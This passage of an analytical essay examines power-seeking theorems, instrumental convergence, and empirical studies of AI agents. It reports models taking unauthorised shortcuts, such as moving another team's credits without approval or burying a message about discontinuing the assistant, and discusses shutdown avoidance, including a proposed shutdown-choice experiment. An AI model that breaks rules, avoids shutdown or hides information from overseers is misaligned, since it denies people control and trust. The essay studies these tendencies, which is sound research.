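Permuting the training reward means changing which final state the grader passes, and this may take only one line of code. The outcomes stay fixed as long as every version uses the same sandbox. Whether the trained model follows the new reward depends on what it tries during training. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, a 2015 algorithm that explored too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. A reward in another room couldn't affect what it learned, so it wasn't retargetable away from the first room. Turner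 and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because a method is useful when it can train an agent for many different tasks.

A language model may be able to take the key but almost never do it. If the starting model takes it once in a million runs, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one of 16,000 training runs will include it. If none does, a grader that passes only states that need the key gives every run the same score, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A penalty for diverging from the reference model can also prevent the swap, as it did in the earlier example with two responses.

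Even if changing the reward changes a model's behaviour, it doesn't follow that the model has the reward as its goal. In a post introducing *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner wrote that the 2021 paper makes this mistake "super strongly" and that the later paper makes it less strongly.

### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to count learned goals directly. They accept that training shapes an agent's goals, so they count only the goals that fit its training record. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is optimal in each state visited during training. They then assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function in this set.

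One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behavior in training was therefore consistent with either the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the shutdown result, the agent reaches a new situation in which one action switches it off. It collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in the 2021 model it would collect that reward at every step. The agent may also be able to reach recurrent states, which it can keep returning to and collecting rewards from.

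Suppose shutdown is optimal under some goal. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state puts the larger reward where the agent can collect it many times, so shutdown stops being optimal. The swap changes rewards only in unvisited states, so the new goal should still fit the training record. If n recurrent states allow this swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the record favour avoiding shutdown.

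A recurrent state allows the swap if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than 1. A state in which the agent can stay qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away at a discount rate of 0.9, or at most 459 steps away at 0.99. The guarantee can be much weaker than the actual tendency. At a discount rate of 0.9, the guarantee covers only half of the goals when there is one such state a single step away. But staying there is worth ten times a single reward, so if both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown in 95% of draws.

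Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like later work to relax:

- The agent learns a goal.
- That goal is a random member of the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The assumption about negative rewards is essential. Suppose the rewards of shutdown and the only recurrent state are −1 and −2, in either order. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 then prefers to shut down, because staying means receiving a negative reward repeatedly.

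The last assumption needs an unlisted counterpart, which is that the agent could not have reached the new states from its training states. Suppose it could have opened a door during training but never did, and the room behind the door has a reward of 0. If we swap that reward with a large one from elsewhere in the new region, opening the door might have been better, in which case the new goal no longer fits the training record.

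For a language model whose state is the full text, both conditions hold whenever the prompt is new. Every text the model can reach contains that prompt, so the model can't move between the training texts and the new ones. However, the text only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state. If a finished response is rewarded only once, as shutdown is, there are no recurrent states and n is 0. An agent with tools could have recurrent states, such as waiting while its files stay the same, if the state includes no log or clock.

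The same separation makes the random-goal assumption very strong. Even if a model gave a million polite replies in training, the training-compatible set for a new prompt would include every assignment of rewards to the new texts. Drawing a goal at random from this set assumes that nothing the model learned carries over, yet people use language models because they apply their training to new prompts. In CoinRun, the set also includes goals that assign arbitrary rewards to the new levels, but the agent behaved as though it had learned a simple goal that applied to both old and new levels.

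In a related criticism, Tarsney argues that power-seeking theorems give only limited support to instrumental convergence when they rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment, because instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for a wide range of both.

### Counting plans instead of goals

One response to this trouble with goals is to count plans. Zack Davis, a writer on AI safety, said in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not "AI psychology". Rob Bensinger gave a longer version in 2023. He imagined drawing a random plan, weighted by length, from all plans that would succeed at some extremely ambitious task, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He thought that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

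Turner answered Davis and Bensinger in January 2026 in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system works out its next action, including its goals and how it searches for plans. He points out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, while theirs is a claim about most successful plans, which he calls success-conditioned convergence. A claim about most successful plans needs a distribution over plans, and weighting plans by length is already an assumption about which ones a system will pick.

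Suppose that a coding agent's best plan uses a colleague's password without permission and works 90% of the time, while its best permitted plan works 80% of the time. The environment determines this gap of ten percentage points, which Turner calls the alignment tax, but not which plan the agent chooses. A system whose only goal is success uses the password, while one that rules out unauthorised access uses the permitted plan. Turner allows that a weaker claim might be true, namely that training a system hard for success tends to make it choose dangerous plans, partly because so many successful plans are dangerous.

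One commenter objected to the word "psychology", arguing that Turner's argument only needs a probability distribution over policies, which may have little to do with how a system makes decisions internally. The objection seems right, but it affects the title more than the argument.

Another commenter defended counting with an analogy from physics. Closing a partition between two containers of gas almost never leaves nearly all the particles on one side, because so few arrangements look like that. This is a good explanation even though a fast enough device could track the particles and trap them on one side. In the same way, the commenter argued, a particular program capable of some task could be deadly because most such programs are. The commenter took no firm view on whether AI resembles the gas. Turner agreed with part of this but rejected the claim that the problem lies in the space of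 programs rather than in how people generate them.

The gas explanation works because nobody has installed the device. Developers of language models do try to steer which plans their models choose, and we can't learn how well they succeed by counting plans.

### What the behavioural studies varied

Researchers have measured how often models take power-seeking shortcuts, but a test of the retargetability theorem would have to keep the environment fixed, permute the goal and count how many goals lead the model to favour each option.

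*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service within budget and can move credits from another team without the required approval. Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for 1,680 runs.

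The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Changing the conditions had these effects:

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| making the policy vague | +4.8 |
| calling success critical | 0.0 |
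| adding a threat to existence to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The blocked version bears on Turner's dispute with Bensinger. An agent could complete the task only by taking the shortcut, so every successful plan broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in only 37 of 210 runs and completed the task in 12% of the valid ones. In many of the others, they may have chosen to fail. GPT-5.5, for example, reported the remaining budget shortfall and left the task unfinished. But some models may not have found a shortcut that worked.

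Clearer rules also helped. In a follow-up on three tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept each task's goal the same and changed the environment around it, the reverse of what the theorem requires. They note that taking shortcuts doesn't by itself confirm instrumental convergence. They also cite the formal work on power-seeking as a basis for treating their empirical question as well-defined. But their shortcut rate is well-defined because a program checks the state of the sandbox after each run, which doesn't depend on the theorems.

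Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran a larger study, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, with 23 models, 11 simulated environments and 628,653 runs. In one environment, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and could bury one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They varied 12 features independently and estimated the effect of each. Six were strategic, such as whether the assistant faced a threat or whether anyone would check its work. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material. The strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of the variation that the 12 features explained.

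This study comes closer to varying the goal. Each environment had eight possible stated goals, including safety, acceleration, individualism and collectivism. The study tested the effects of stating a goal and of making it conflict with what people wanted. When either had a clear effect on a model in an environment, the effect went in the expected direction 92% of the time. But the eight goals aren't permutations of one another, because no swap of outcomes turns individualism into collectivism. The main analysis compares stating a goal with stating none. Creating a conflict also changed the environment, because it involved adding messages or documents.

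The feature most relevant to the theorems was whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. An agent that cares only about outcomes should lose interest in an action that no longer affects them, but this feature had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues read this as some evidence that consequences weren't strongly driving the behaviour, but caution that the cues were subtle and that they don't know what the models believed. *Instrumental Choices* found a larger effect when a shortcut became useless, but the shortcut was permitted in both versions compared, so the result is little evidence of what would lead a model to break rules.

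The overall rates don't apply to ordinary use either, because early versions of the environments usually produced no misbehaviour and the researchers changed them until some appeared. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that their work provides no direct evidence on instrumental convergence. Citing Turner's 2026 post, they say such evidence would require an explicit model of how a language model makes decisions.

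The other two studies use the same scenarios. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and self-replication. It used them to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Each scenario has its own context and task, so switching scenarios changes both the environment and the goal. Comparing training methods doesn't permute goals either.

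Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave these scenarios to six versions of the Qwen3 model and added one of two short endings to the prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy. The rates, in per cent, were:

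| Qwen3 version | Ending that encourages such strategies | Ending that forbids them |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91 | 23.53 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 |
| 30B Base | 60.00 | 25.35 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 |

The figures for 30B Instruct correspond to 58 and 2 answers out of 71, although the benchmark has 76 scenarios. The drop is large either way. Hoscilowicz kept each scenario fixed while changing the prompt, but the two endings tell the model which means to use and leave its final goal the same. The drop shows that a prompt can redirect what these models write. It doesn't show that most final goals would lead them to the same means, and the models only wrote answers and didn't act in an environment.

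### A direct test

A direct test could use a small sandbox with five possible final layouts of files, named after colours. The run is about to end. The agent can confirm this, which leaves the red layout in place, or extend the run and then install any one of the other four. The experiment would go like this:

1. A program lists every layout that the agent can reach after each choice and confirms that there are one and four.
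2. The prompt ranks the five layouts and mentions no other goal. There are 120 possible rankings, and the experimenters use them all.
3. Every layout takes the same number of commands to reach, so no option is less work.
4. Before the first run, the experimenters publish the count they expect and say how they will treat refusals.
5. They run each ranking 21 times per model, 2,520 runs in all, and record whether the agent extends the run more often than not.

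The prompt ranks only the layouts, which settles the earlier question of what the reward is defined over. An agent that follows the ranking should extend the run under 96 rankings and let it end under 24.

That count isn't enough, since other kinds of agent would also satisfy the theorem. A second sandbox should reverse the numbers, so that the agent can choose among four layouts if it lets the run end and gets only one if it extends the run. Different ways of choosing then leave different patterns:

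| How the agent chooses | Rankings under which it extends: one layout now, four later | Rankings under which it extends: four layouts now, one later |
|---|---|---|
| follows the ranking | 96 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
| always extends the run | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| never extends the run | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| picks a layout at random | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

In the first sandbox, every agent except the one that never extends the run meets the four-to-one ratio. Only the agent that follows the ranking produces 96 and 24. The experimenters could then forbid extending the run without approval and repeat both versions. If a model follows the ranking when it has permission but always lets the run end when it doesn't, the rules determine its behaviour, and the number of layouts matters only when the model has permission to extend the run.

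With 21 runs per ranking, the test would sometimes misclassify a model that is close to indifferent. If the model's true probability of extending a run is 60%, it will extend a majority of the 21 runs about 83% of the time.

Since the prompt supplies the goals, this experiment can't show which goals a model learned in training. To find out, the experimenters could write five graders, each passing a different layout, and train ten copies of a model with each. None of the 50 copies would face a choice about shutdown during training. In the test, each copy would enter an unfamiliar sandbox where accepting shutdown leaves in place the layout it learned to produce, while continuing to run lets it install any of four others and remain there.

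If the copies had learned random goals from Krakovna and Kramar's set, and their other assumptions held, an average of at least 40 of the 50 should avoid shutdown. If the copies had instead carried over the goal of producing the layout that their grader passed, all 50 should accept shutdown.
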